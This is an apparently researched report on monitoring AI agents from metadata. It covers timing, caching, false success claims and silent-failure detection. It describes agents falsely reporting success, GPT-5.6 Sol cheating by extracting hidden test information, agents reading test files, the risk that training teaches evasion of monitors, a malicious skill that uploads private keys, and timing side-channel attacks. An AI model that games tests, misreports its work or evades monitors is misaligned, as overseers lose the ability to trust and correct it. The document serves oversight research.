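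An unusually fast first token suggests caching. When a model reads a prompt, it computes intermediate results for each token, and the provider can keep these for later requests that begin with the same text. Agents benefit a lot from this because they resend their history with every call. Suppose a server reads 10,000 tokens per second. A 20,000-token prompt takes 2 seconds to read without a cache, but 0.1 seconds if the cache covers the first 19,000 tokens. Many providers also report how many tokens came from the cache, which is better evidence than the delay.

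Caches expire, so a long wait for approval can slow down the next model call as well. The log would then show two delays with one cause, and the second would look like a problem at the provider.

How long a user takes to approve a step can show how carefully they supervise the agent. If someone approves a 400-line edit after one second, they haven't read it. A long pause is harder to interpret. If run B asked for approval five times, the 230 seconds could be five careful reviews of 46 seconds each, or four instant approvals and one long absence. The times of the individual decisions would distinguish these patterns, but a single long wait could still mean that the user was reading closely or was away.

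### Identifying a model from its rhythm

Generation speed might also help an operator tell whether a provider has quietly replaced the model, a problem raised in the previous section. In *LLMs Have Rhythm*, Alhazbi, Hussain and colleagues (2025) tried to identify models from the time between their tokens. They had in mind a user who pays for a supposedly original model and suspects that the seller just forwards requests to another company.

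Alhazbi and colleagues first ran 16 small open models, from five families, on one computer with the same prompts. On its graphics processor, the average gap between tokens ranged from 2.9 milliseconds for the smallest Llama model to 9.9 milliseconds for the largest Gemma model. The distribution of gaps was narrow for some models and broad for others. But related models could have similar averages, such as 3.8, 4.2 and 4.4 milliseconds for three Phi models.

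When Alhazbi and colleagues moved the same models from the graphics processor to the CPU, the gaps between tokens grew to between 20 and 140 milliseconds. The change of hardware slowed generation about tenfold, while the slowest model on the graphics processor was only about three and a half times slower than the fastest. They say an operator can calibrate the method to the hardware and recalibrate if it changes. That works for someone who runs the model, but a customer of a cloud service usually doesn't know when the hardware changes.

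For the harder test, Alhazbi and colleagues collected encrypted traffic from ten commercial models through the websites of OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. They computed 36 features from the sizes and arrival times of packets, and trained a neural network on them. They report a weighted F1 score of 85% on traffic from another day. This score is an average over the models that gives more weight to those with more data. The score fell to 74% on traffic from another network and 71% through a virtual private network, which sends traffic through an intermediate server.

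These scores are far better than guessing among ten models, but they don't come from timing alone, because the features include packet sizes. Companies may package their output differently, so the classifier could learn to recognise the website as well as the model. Such a classifier would still expose a seller who forwards requests without repackaging the responses, but it would be less useful for detecting that a company had replaced one of its own models with another.

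Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, report a much higher balanced accuracy (the average of the recall for each model) of 97.7% for a classifier that identified which of ten open models had produced a response. The dataset contains 60,000 interactions, made by sending each of 60 prompts to each model 100 times.

But Pouryousef and colleagues ran the models on their own server, kept the prompt fixed when comparing them, and had the classifier choose only among models it knew. These conditions make the task easier than recognising a commercial model on ordinary customer requests, so the 97.7% doesn't show that the method has improved since Alhazbi and colleagues' experiment. Pouryousef and colleagues also note that their timing measurements can't separate token generation from the effects of the serving software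 and the grouping of tokens into packets.

### Why some text comes out faster

Even the same model on the same hardware may not run at a constant speed. One reason is speculative decoding. *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference* (Carlini and Nasr, 2024) describes this and several related methods. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model then checks them all at once, which takes much less time than generating them itself. If every token passes, the server accepts the draft and the small model continues. Otherwise, the server discards the draft from the first token that fails and tries again.

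Suppose the small model drafts four tokens at a time. If a user asks the agent to count to 100, the large model will probably accept nearly every drafted token. If the user asks for an unusual program, it may reject many drafts at the first or second token. The tokens therefore arrive faster for the counting request, although both replies come from the same model.

Carlini and Nasr looked for this effect in OpenAI's models by timing the first 100 tokens of easy and hard replies. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 wrote both at the same speed. The preview of GPT-4 Turbo was 10% faster on easy requests, and the April 2024 version was twice as fast. They couldn't see which method OpenAI used, and the models are old, so the exact ratios are weak evidence about current services.

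They then tested whether timing could reveal which of two prompts a user had sent. One asked for the first 50 numbers in order and the other for 50 random numbers. They sent 500 requests to GPT-3.5 to learn the typical timing of each, and another 500 as a test. Timing identified the prompt with 94.7% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

With Claude 3 Opus, the same attack was right only 60% of the time, because Anthropic's servers sometimes put several tokens into one packet. Each token came with a large amount of formatting, so Carlini and Nasr could estimate the number of tokens in a packet from its size. Correcting for this raised accuracy to 100%. A monitor that records only when data arrives could have the same problem, because the time between packets can be a poor measure of the time between tokens.

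Telling two known prompts apart is an easy test, but Carlini and Nasr could also tell medical conversations from programming ones, a privacy problem covered later under traffic analysis. The main consequence for a monitor is that it can no longer infer the length of an output directly from the time it took. If a model writes easy text twice as fast, ten seconds of output could be 500 tokens or 1,000. A drop in speed could also mean that the agent has moved from routine text to something less predictable.

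### Durations and token counts across many runs

Individual run times are noisy, but some of the noise averages out over many runs. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses times and logged events from Claude Code to study how much people let an agent do by itself. Anthropic calls each run a "turn", which starts when Claude begins to work and ends when Claude finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts.

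The median run duration stayed at about 45 seconds, with little change over several months. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then declined somewhat. The rise was smooth across model releases, and Anthropic takes this as a sign that better models weren't the only cause. Users may also have trusted Claude with larger tasks.

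Anthropic calls duration an "imperfect proxy for autonomy", since a better model may do the same work faster and users may set harder tasks. Duration also depends on the speed setting, and Claude Opus 4.6 has a mode that generates output 2.5 times as fast. A 45-minute run spent entirely on generating output would take 18 minutes in that mode, even though the agent acted just as independently.

Approval records are more direct evidence of supervision. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of runs compared with 5% for new users, so fewer approvals don't necessarily mean they had become careless. Anthropic's explanation is that people stop approving every step and instead watch the agent and intervene when necessary.

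This is plausible, but the comparison may partly reflect who keeps using the product. All the accounts compared were opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February 2026 had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have supervised Claude differently from the start.

Anthropic had to use content to find out why people interrupted, so Claude read a sample of 500,000 interruptions and grouped the reasons. In 32% of cases the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7% the user had already received enough help to continue alone. A log records all three as interruptions, so a monitor that counted each one as a failure would misclassify some successful runs.

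Most of Anthropic's findings about other companies' agents also came from reading content. Claude rated nearly a million tool calls from the public API, which those companies use to access Anthropic's models, and judged that 73% had some human involvement. Anthropic treats this as an upper limit because Claude sometimes reported a human where there was none. Anthropic couldn't reliably link separate requests into runs, so it couldn't measure how long these agents had worked.

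OpenRouter, which forwards requests to hundreds of models from different providers, has broader but less detailed data. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed metadata from billions of these requests, containing more than 100 trillion tokens. The average prompt grew from around 1,500 tokens to over 6,000, and the average response from about 150 to 400. The spread of agents could explain this, since their prompts grow with every step, but so could people pasting in long documents.

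A more specific sign of agents is the finish reason, a field that records why the model stopped writing. "Tool call" means that it stopped to request a tool. Aubakirova and colleagues found that tool use was increasing, but they measured the share of tokens in requests that ended this way, not the share of responses. For example, if 10 of 100 requests end in a tool call and contain 20,000 tokens each, while the other 90 contain 2,000 each, those 10 account for 53% of the tokens but only 10% of the responses. The field doesn't record whether the customer's software ran the tool or whether the tool worked.

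Aubakirova and colleagues conclude that the median request is now part of an "agent-like loop". Their averages don't establish this, because a minority of very long prompts can raise an average without changing the median. Their data suggests there was such a minority, since programming prompts routinely exceeded 20,000 tokens while those in other categories stayed fairly short.

Those categories came from the content of prompts, which the researchers did not see themselves. OpenRouter had run a Google classifier on about 0.25% of prompts, from users who had agreed to this in return for lower prices. The classifier read at most the first 1,000 characters, which in an agent's prompt may contain the developer's standing instructions but none of the user's request.

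| Study | Measured without content | Required content |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Duration of runs, automatic approval, interruptions | Complexity and success of tasks, risk, human involvement in API tool calls, reasons for stopping |
| Aubakirova and colleagues | Prompt and response lengths, share of tokens in requests that ended in a tool call | Task categories, including the length of programming prompts |

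In both studies, metadata showed what had changed, but the explanation came from content or remained a guess.

### Delays that have nothing to do with the agent

An operator who watches single runs also has to rule out causes outside the agent. Several of them produce similar delays:

| Cause | Effect on the timing | What it can look like |
|---|---|---|
| Server load | Longer queues, so the first token comes later | A longer prompt |
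| Batching, in which one server generates text for several users together | Slower tokens when the batch is large | A larger model |
| Network | Late or irregular packets, sometimes with several tokens in each | A change in the model's rhythm |
| Caching | A fast first token when the cache has the text, a slow one when it doesn't | A change in server load |
| Update to the model or the serving software | A lasting change in speed | A different agent, or a change in its task |

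As with tool order, an update can make an old baseline useless. Carlini and Nasr trained their attack on one day and repeated it over a month. It kept working on two Claude models. On GPT-3.5 it worked for most of the month, then suddenly did no better than guessing, probably because OpenAI had changed how it served the model. On GPT-4 Turbo its accuracy declined slowly, and they couldn't tell whether OpenAI was gradually changing its systems or customers were using the model differently.

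An operator can rule out some of these causes by comparing each run with others that used the same model at the same time. If they all slowed down at two o'clock, the agent is probably not responsible. The operator can also send the provider a short, fixed test request every few minutes. If the test slows down along with the agent, the provider or the network is the more likely cause, but the agent's prompts, its cache or the difficulty of its text may still explain a slowdown that doesn't affect the test.

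### Slow attacks and fast failures

Some attacks are designed to slow a model's responses. *Speedbumps* (2026) describes inputs that keep a model from ending its answer or make it reason for much longer, sometimes while it still gives a useful reply. These should show up as high token counts. *Speedbumps* also introduces its own attack, which makes speculative decoding less efficient. If the reply keeps its usual length, the only sign of this attack is slower output, which a busy server would also cause.

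Most harmful actions needn't take longer than harmless ones. Emailing a customer list to a stranger takes about as long as emailing an invoice to a colleague. Even if malicious runs did contain more slow steps, a slow step would be weak evidence of malice. Suppose one run in 1,000 is malicious, and that 5% of malicious runs contain a step longer than a minute, compared with 1% of good ones. Among 100,000 runs, an alarm for such steps would flag 5 malicious runs and 999 good ones. Only about 0.5% of the flagged runs would be malicious, which is almost five times the rate among all runs but still very low.

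Latency is better at revealing mechanical trouble. An unresponsive tool, a series of retries or an agent repeating the same step will usually lengthen a run. An operator may want to stop such a run whatever the agent intended. Run A's 235 seconds of tool time would be a good reason to check whether its tests were stuck.

A mistake in the work itself often takes no extra time. If the agent in the invoice example had typed a tax rate of 0.12 instead of 0.21, the edit would have been the same size and taken about as long, and the tests might still have passed if none checked the rate. A failure can also make a run faster. An agent that skipped the tests would have saved 8.4 seconds, and one that gave up after reading the first file would have finished even sooner.

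## Does "task completed" mean that the task was done?

A run that leaves a wrong tax rate in the code can still end with the status "completed". What that status is worth depends on who set it and what they checked. This table ranks five signals of completion by their independence from the agent, from least to most independent:

| Signal | Who produces it | How it can be wrong | Does checking it require content? |
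|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own statement | The model, or the software that records how the model stopped | The agent is mistaken or never checked its work | Yes, someone has to compare the claim with the work |
| Exit code 0 | The program that the agent ran | The program ran without an error but did the wrong thing | Yes, to find out what the program did |
| Passing tests | A test suite, usually written by developers | The tests miss the fault, or the agent has seen or changed them | The tests examine the work, but the monitor needs only their result |
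| Verified change of state | A separate program that inspects the database or other system | The expected state is wrong, or the agent broke a rule on the way to it | The program reads the data and must know the goal, but the monitor needs only the verdict |
| Later acceptance or reversal | A user, customer or reviewer | People overlook faults, disagree or never respond | The person examines the work, but the monitor needs only the decision |

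An exit code is the number a program returns when it stops, and 0 normally means that no error occurred. The agent chooses the command, so it can influence the code. In a Unix shell, a command that runs the tests and ends with "|| true" returns 0 even if every test fails.

Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) give a more serious example in *AgentSpy*. They added a malicious script to a skill, which is a folder of instructions and programs an agent can use. The script uploads the user's private keys, then runs the check the user expected. The agent's record contains one tool call with exit code 0.

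Independence also depends on what the checker looks at. A customer who clicks "resolved" after reading the agent's closing message is only repeating the agent's claim that it issued a refund. The customer would check that claim by opening the account a week later to see whether the refund had arrived.

### How often agents claim success falsely

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compares agents' claims with their results. Its main data are 9,876 runs on tau-squared-bench, a set of customer-service tasks with simulated airline, retail and telecom customers. A program checked the final state of the system against the required one and found that 1,730 runs failed.

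Advani searched the closing messages of the failed runs for phrases that claim success, such as "successfully", or admit failure, such as "I cannot". The agent claimed success in 616 failed runs (36%), admitted failure in 753 (44%) and was unclear in the rest. Human review of 200 of the clear cases confirmed 91.5% of their labels.

False claims of success made up almost half of the failures in the airline and retail tasks but only 3% in telecom. The simulated telecom customer can also check and change the state of the system, which may expose a false claim. Advani treats this as a hypothesis because only one domain worked this way and it produced just 15 false claims. GPT-5.2 claimed success in 13% of its failed runs and Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview in 79%, so a model trained to reason at length did not report its failures more accurately.

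An operator who sees a claim of success needs to know what share of such claims are false. Even if all 8,146 successful runs ended with a claim of success, 616 of the 8,762 claims, or 7%, would be false. A claim would then be useful evidence, raising the probability of success from 82% to 93%.

A second benchmark, AppWorld, is closer to what a metadata monitor would see. Its agents operate simulated email, payment and shopping apps, then write "success" or "fail" to a database. Two of the four agent designs wrote "success" every time they finished, so their status gave no information about the quality of the work. The other two sometimes wrote "fail", but they wrote "success" in 1,425 (76%) of their 1,879 failed runs that had a status.

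In Advani's counts, these two designs wrote "success" 2,014 times, and 71% of those statuses were false. They wrote "fail" 454 times, and every one of those runs had failed. An operator could therefore trust a reported failure but not a reported success. The models were old, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, so 71% is a poor estimate for current agents.

### Why reading the run may not help

Many operators ask a second language model to read the run and judge whether the agent succeeded. Advani tested five such judges with five prompts on about 300 tau-squared-bench runs. One prompt included the whole run, one left out the closing message, and one left out everything the agent had written to the customer. Another included a checklist, and the last told the judge to go through the run step by step.

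Across all combinations, the AUROC for telling false successes from true ones ranged from 0.458, slightly worse than chance, to 0.640, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 without the closing message. Sonnet scored 0.632 when given the benchmark's list of expected actions, so missing information about the task doesn't explain the low scores.

Advani's explanation is that judges mistake a confident ending for evidence of completion. Consistent with this, they rated runs that admitted failure much lower than runs that falsely claimed success. But confident endings can't be the whole explanation, because removing the closing message raised Sonnet's score only from 0.576 to 0.640 and GPT-4o's from 0.488 to 0.521.

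Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found a similar result using one prompt on an older version of the benchmark. Their judge, a Mistral model, classified 99% of runs as failures, and its confidence in that verdict gave an AUROC of 0.433. They point out that a successful run can end with the same polite transfer to a human as a failed one. All of Advani's judges came out in 2024 or 2025, and newer models may do better.

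A simple classifier trained on the words in each run did better than the judges, with an AUROC of about 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. When it flagged 10% of runs, it caught 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge, although half of its alarms were false. However, it has to read the content of the runs, and its AUROC fell below 0.70 when Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or the reverse.

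The AppWorld classifier used only the sequence of calls to the apps and reached 0.95, but all the runs in the comparison had failed. The classifier predicted whether a failing agent would write "success" or "fail", which an operator can already read in the log. Advani did not test whether it could distinguish false successes from real ones, so the score is weaker support for monitoring without content than it appears.

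### What passing tests can miss

Tests are better evidence than the agent's statement because they check the work itself. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared test results with the judgments of four maintainers of three open-source projects, who reviewed 296 code changes written by AI. METR estimates that the maintainers would reject about half of the changes that passed the tests, even after adjusting for inconsistent reviewing.

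The reasons for rejection included poor style, damage to other code and failure to fix the original problem, so a rejected change could still have done what the user asked. Tests can also reject a working solution because, as OpenAI notes, developers often write them to validate one particular change. In a small check, METR found this problem in only 1 of 27 issues.

Human acceptance is also an imperfect signal. METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. They were reviewing old issues without their usual automated checks, which may have made them stricter or less accurate. Still, an operator who counted every rejection as a failed run would have mislabelled about a third of these changes.

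Bühler and colleagues looked for problems in runs that had passed. Their software, AgentSpy, records the system calls and network traffic of the agent and every program it starts. They ran three models on 77 tasks, three times each, and kept the 88 combinations of task and model in which all three runs passed every test. Two of the researchers then inspected AgentSpy's reports.

The paper reports activity unrelated to the task in 16 of the 88 combinations (18%). In six tasks, all with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the agent read the benchmark's test files. The paper also reports 15 combinations in which the agent solved the task without the guidance supplied with it. In two of these, it ran the benchmark's reference solution instead of working out the answer.

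These figures overstate how often a single run misbehaved, because a combination was flagged if any one of its three runs did. "Unrelated" is also a broad category. It includes an agent's use of DuckDuckGo to check whether citations were real, which many users would consider reasonable.

Most of these findings depend on file paths, which count as content:

| Finding | Combinations | If file paths are removed |
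|---|---|---|
| Unrequested network access | 8 | Still visible if host names remain |
| Reading test files | 6 | Lost, since the log shows only that the agent read a file |
| Exploring the machine | 5 | Mostly lost, though commands such as "find" may give a hint |
| Reusing the reference solution | 2 | Lost unless the command includes the script's name |
| Ignoring some or all of the guidance | 14 | Lost, since nothing identifies the guidance files |

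Host names are also content when the agent supplies them, so the network findings could not be made from a strict metadata log either. The log would show that the agent opened a connection, but not that it connected to a search engine.

Bühler and colleagues did test files, commands and hosts separately, but to measure whether repeated runs of one task resembled each other more than they resembled runs of another task. With GPT-5.6 Terra, this held for 73 of 77 tasks when they used all three kinds of data, 69 with commands alone and 65 with files alone. Commands therefore provide a lot of information about which task an agent is doing, but the experiment didn't measure whether they also reveal that the agent read the tests while doing it.

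One compromise is to classify each path on the user's machine and export only its category, such as "workspace", "guidance", "tests" or "other". The categories count as metadata because they come from a fixed list. They would preserve the six test-file findings without revealing file names, provided someone had correctly marked the test files beforehand.

### When the result is right but the procedure is wrong

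Comparing the final state of a database with the required state catches an agent that promises a refund and never issues it, but it checks only the result. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) re-examines successful runs by three models on tau-bench, the predecessor of tau-squared-bench. It checks whether each agent followed the company's rules, described those rules and the customer's data accurately, did what it claimed, respected the customer's wishes and answered every question.

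Between 27% and 78% of the successes, depending on the model and domain, broke at least one of these requirements. Mistral-Large-3, for example, invented prices and confirmation numbers. The researchers used GPT-5 to find the violations and checked all 131 flagged airline successes by hand, confirming about 94% to 95%. This check doesn't show how many violations GPT-5 missed.

*Willful Disobedience* (2026) reports an even higher share on tau-squared-bench, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet committed violations in 48 of 58 successful runs. The count includes violations that may be harmless, such as sending the customer a message and calling a tool in the same step, which breaks the benchmark's protocol.

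The state check can also be wrong. Cao and colleagues found tasks whose definitions left out a legitimate solution, so the check penalised agents that used it. In other runs, the simulated customer confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message. The agent had no chance to perform the action but still received credit.

### How the treatment of cheating changes the score

When an agent passes the tests by breaking the rules, researchers have to decide whether to count the run as a success. METR (2026) faced this decision in June with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR was estimating the model's time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The test included over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to the Transformer news article *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

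METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested in the same harness. The estimate depended heavily on how METR treated these runs:

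| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon (hours) | 95% confidence interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| Run is discarded | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| Counts as success | Over 270 | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although the model behaved the same way in both. METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement.

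Whether cheating counts as success also affects the reported quality of a monitor. Suppose that 20 of 100 runs fail the tests and 10 of the other 80 pass by cheating. A monitor that flags 18 of the ordinary failures and none of the cheats has a recall of 90% if cheating counts as success, but only 60% if it counts as failure. A paper that labels runs by test results alone would report 90%.

### When the signal is also the target

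A completion signal becomes less reliable when a developer trains an agent to produce it. Reinforcement learning has the agent attempt many tasks and makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. If the score depends only on passing tests, training rewards copying a hidden answer as much as solving the problem.

Suppose honest work passes the tests 40% of the time and cheating passes 90% of the time. At first the agent cheats in 5% of runs, and after training it cheats in half of them:

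| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that pass the tests | 42.5% | 65% |
| Runs that pass through honest work | 38% | 20% |
| Share of passes that are honest | 89% | 31% |

An operator who looks only at the pass rate would see a large improvement, even though the amount of honest work had almost halved. METR's results don't prove that this happened to GPT-5.6 Sol. METR notes that prompts and task wording can also affect how often a model cheats.

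Vendors can also have a financial reason to overcount completed tasks. A vendor that charges for each resolved ticket earns more if it defines "resolved" loosely, for example by including tickets where the customer hasn't replied for a day, even though some of those customers will have given up.

Training an agent against a monitor's alarms is risky for the same reason, because the agent can avoid an alarm either by behaving better or by hiding its misbehaviour better. METR says it could become more worried if future models showed much less misconduct, since they might have learned to evade detection. Advani tried a simple disguise by having GPT-4o rewrite the closing messages of honest failures in a confident style. The rewriting changed the text classifier's verdict in 10 of 50 cases and each of two judges' verdicts in 11 of 45, though the agents' actions were the same.

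### Checks outside the agent's reach

Completion signals are still useful when they come from a check the agent doesn't control. A company can run hidden tests on a separate machine, or have its payment system confirm that a refund went through. The agent can't pass either check just by claiming success, and the monitor only has to store whether the check passed and when. That record is more useful than a full transcript that ends in a false claim of success.

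However, the agent must not be able to access the check. METR's tests were supposed to be hidden, but GPT-5.6 Sol obtained information about them. The check also covers only what its author thought to include. In the invoice example, hidden tests could catch a wrong tax rate, and a mail server could confirm that a message was sent, but neither would detect that the agent had also sent the customer list to a stranger.

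Checking whether a task was done also requires knowing the correct result. Benchmarks specify it in advance, and a company can do the same for routine work such as refunds. For an unusual request, the required result is described in the user's prompt, so a person or program has to read the prompt to set up the check. Otherwise, the monitor has to rely on weaker evidence, such as whether the run was unusually long or repetitive.

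## Can the shape of a run show that it failed?

A monitor that can't check the result of a run can still look at its shape: how many steps it took, which tools the agent used and whether it looped. Operators would most like to use shape to detect silent failures, which are runs that miss their goal without an error, crash or other explicit warning. Published results vary widely. Pathak, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories*, classified runs with up to 98% accuracy. The best measure of shape that Naagarajan and Streif tested had an AUROC of only 0.716. Accuracy and AUROC are different measures, but much of the gap comes from what each team counted as a failure.

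### Labels that overlap with the features

Pathak and colleagues recorded runs of two multi-agent systems, one that answers questions about the stock market and one that researches and writes documents. They described each run with 16 features covering token counts, delays, the path through the agents and tools, the prompts, and the model. They trained XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, on labelled runs. It correctly classified 98.0% of new stock-market runs and 94.8% of new writing runs.

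Whether or not its final answer was right, a run was labelled anomalous if it left the path an annotator expected for that request (which the researchers call drift), if a step returned an error, or if the system used any agent or tool more than once. A run that followed the expected path to a wrong answer would be labelled normal. Under the last rule, a run would be anomalous if an agent tested its code, fixed a bug and tested again, even if the code then worked.

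About half of the anomalous stock-market runs contained a repeated agent or tool. The most influential features included the counts of tools used, total steps and distinct steps. A run with more tool calls than distinct tools must have repeated one, so these counts nearly reveal the label. The 98% result therefore mainly shows that a classifier can infer the labelling rules from the counts. Runs with errors were also labelled anomalous, although a failure that returns an error isn't silent.

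Some features came from content, such as the text of the prompts and how similar they were. These mattered less than the path features, but Pathak and colleagues report no result without the content features. They also say the stock-market dataset has 4,275 runs, but their counts of 1,804 normal and 2,921 anomalous runs add up to 4,725. The 4,275 is probably a typo, because the reported accuracy, precision and recall fit a 15% test set from 4,725 runs but not one from 4,275.

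XGBoost missed 13 of the 438 anomalous runs in the stock-market test, and these were the closest thing in the data to silent failures. According to Pathak and colleagues, they tended to be short runs that had drifted without repeating a step or returning an error, so their features looked normal.

### What happens with verified outcomes

Naagarajan and Streif built SILENT-Bench from the simulated airline and retail customers of tau-bench. They labelled each run by comparing the final database with the required one. Their main detection test has 660 runs by an agent based on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, and only 64 of them succeeded. This table gives the AUROC of each measure:

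| Measure | What it uses | All runs | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step count | Metadata | 0.716 | 0.769 | 0.585 |
| Cycle detection | Tool names, arguments and text | 0.670 | Not given | Not given |
| Transcript length | Metadata | 0.640 | 0.740 | 0.456 |
| Unusual transitions between tools | Metadata | 0.619 | Not given | Not given |
| Similarity of the text to successful runs | Content | 0.551 | 0.694 | 0.612 |
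| Language model as judge | Content | 0.433 | 0.417 | 0.521 |
| Internal activations | The model's internal state | 0.787 | 0.783 | 0.794 |

(The score for all runs can be lower than both domain scores because it also compares failed runs in one domain with successful runs in the other.)

Step count did better than either method that read the text. But the text score may be unusually low, because it depended on which model played the customer. It was 0.805 in a smaller set of runs with GPT-4o as the customer, and fell to 0.547 when Naagarajan and Streif replaced GPT-4o with an open model.

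Internal activations are the numbers a model computes as it processes text, so only someone who runs the model can record them. They gave the best overall score, but on airline tasks they did only slightly better than a count of steps. Naagarajan and Streif report that activations had a clear statistical advantage over transcript length, but they do not report a statistical test against step count.

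Transcript length predicted failure on airline tasks because failing agents kept trying for longer before they gave up. On retail tasks, failed runs were slightly shorter than successful ones, so flagging long runs was a little worse than guessing. The retail score is based on only 18 successful runs, too few to show that the relationship reversed. But an operator who tested the rule on airline tasks and then used it on retail tasks would have had no warning that it had lost nearly all its predictive value.

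### When a long run is a bad sign

Coding agents usually take longer when they fail. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) reports that failed runs were 12.6% to 82.5% longer on average, depending on the agent and the benchmark. In *Beyond Resolution Rates*, Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) examined 9,374 runs by 19 agents on 500 software bugs and found that every agent's failed runs were longer than its successful ones, by 14% to 112%.

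The pattern reversed when Mehtiyev and Assunção compared different agents on the same bug, with successful agents averaging 44.0 steps and unsuccessful ones 39.6. They conclude that length partly reflects the difficulty of the task. For example, an agent might take 20 steps on every easy bug and 60 on every hard one, and solve 90 of 100 easy bugs but only 30 of 100 hard ones. Its failed runs would average 55 steps and its successful runs 30, even though length is unrelated to success among bugs of the same difficulty.

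Run length can help an operator detect failures when one agent works on a mix of tasks, because harder tasks tend to take more steps and fail more often. Mehtiyev and Assunção's advice against using length alone therefore goes too far for this operator. Their effect sizes are equivalent to an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.78, depending on the agent. In the invented example, flagging every 60-step run would catch 70 of the 80 failures but also flag 30 of the 120 successes. The monitor would be detecting hard bugs rather than failure itself, so it would miss every failure on an easy bug and raise many more false alarms if users started to set harder tasks that the agent could solve.

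The link between run length and failure also depends on the software's stopping rule. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), failed runs were longer than successful ones in three of four datasets. The exception was BFCL, which ends a round as soon as the model does anything other than call a tool, so a struggling agent can't keep exploring.

Mehtiyev and Assunção prefer to look at an agent's first ten steps. Agents that read more before their first edit solved more bugs, with a rank correlation of 0.68 across the 19 agents, and they suggest that a monitor could flag runs that start editing too early. But they also found that each agent kept much the same habits on simple and complex bugs, so early editing may identify a weak agent without showing which of its runs failed.

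### Runs that simply stop

Most failures in SILENT-Bench were omissions, in which the agent stops while the goal is still within reach. In one airline run, the agent had to change a reservation. It looked up the customer's details but transferred the conversation to a human without making the change. The run took four steps, produced no error and ended politely.

An omission like this barely changes the shape of a run. Some tau-bench tasks require no change to the database, and on those tasks a run that ends with the same transfer counts as a success. A monitor can't distinguish that success from the failure without seeing the customer's request.

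Detectors that look for repetition find little evidence of failure when an agent just stops. One part of the cycle detector counted repeated tool calls and repeated transitions between tools. It found some repetition in 27% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones, and its AUROC was 0.570. The 0.670 in the table comes from combining this count with a search for similar passages in the agent's text, so it is too high as a measure of what the detector could do with metadata alone.

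Naagarajan and Streif also tested 73 failures with no tool errors against 62 successes, combining runs from several experiments. Even the AUROC of the internal activations, the best measure in the table, fell to 0.624 because this set excluded the easier failures that had raised the average.

### Training on labelled failures

A monitor can do better if it learns from confirmed failures as well as successes. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) converted runs into sequences of actions, usually tool names, and recorded which action could follow which. For some coding agents, they had to take the action from the command, which is content.

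Checking only whether a new run stayed within the recorded transitions predicted failure no better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.50. The records included both failed and successful runs, so a failed run could consist entirely of familiar transitions. Cho and colleagues therefore trained a classifier on more detailed features, including how often each action occurred, how surprising the transitions were, message lengths, timing and error rates. Its AUROC on new runs was 0.799 for the coding harness SWE-agent and 0.941 for telecom customers in tau-squared-bench. On the coding runs, structural features reached 0.790, compared with 0.659 for length alone.

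These results are the best evidence that metadata can reveal failure, but the detectors need labelled failures from a similar system. When Cho and colleagues trained detectors on one model's customer-service runs and tested them on another's, the average AUROC was 0.786, compared with 0.877 when the training and test runs came from the same model. Some of this performance may also come from recognising difficult tasks, since the models had worked on the same set of tasks.

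The classifier could also make predictions before a run had finished. Halfway through a coding run, its AUROC was 0.722, compared with 0.784 at the end. Since guessing gives 0.5, the classifier had 78% of its final advantage over guessing by that point. Dividing the two scores directly gives 92%, which overstates its performance because it includes the 0.5 that guessing would achieve.

Cho and colleagues also built a simpler monitor, which raises an alarm when an agent keeps cycling through a few actions. On SWE-agent it reached an F1 score of 0.904 and raised the alarm, on average, 32% of the way through a run. But 84.3% of these runs failed, so flagging every run would have scored 0.914. The monitor's precision of 85.9% and recall of 95.5% imply that it also flagged about 84% of the successful runs, so an operator who stopped every flagged run would have lost most of the successes.

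### Finding the step where a run failed

Once an operator knows that a run failed, they need to find out where. Naagarajan and Streif tried to do this by replaying failed runs and checking after each step whether the correct actions could still bring the database to the required state. The decisive step is the first one after which this is no longer possible. If an agent cancelled the wrong booking and nothing could restore it, the cancellation would be the decisive step.

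Only 66 of the 596 failures (11%) had such a step. The share was 36% for airline tasks and 2% for retail. An omission has no decisive step because the goal remains within reach, so by convention the benchmark uses the point where the agent gave up, which is either the transfer to a human or the last tool call. This point usually comes at the end of the run.

A rule that always picks the last step can therefore score very well without using any content. In a separate set of Llama runs, it was right for 67% of the larger model's airline failures, and for 88% and 96% of the smaller model's airline and retail failures. It could not be wrong on 14 of the smaller model's 34 failed airline runs, because they had only one step. Among 38 failures where replay confirmed the decisive step, the best rule based on position was right 44% of the time, compared with 42.5% for a random guess.

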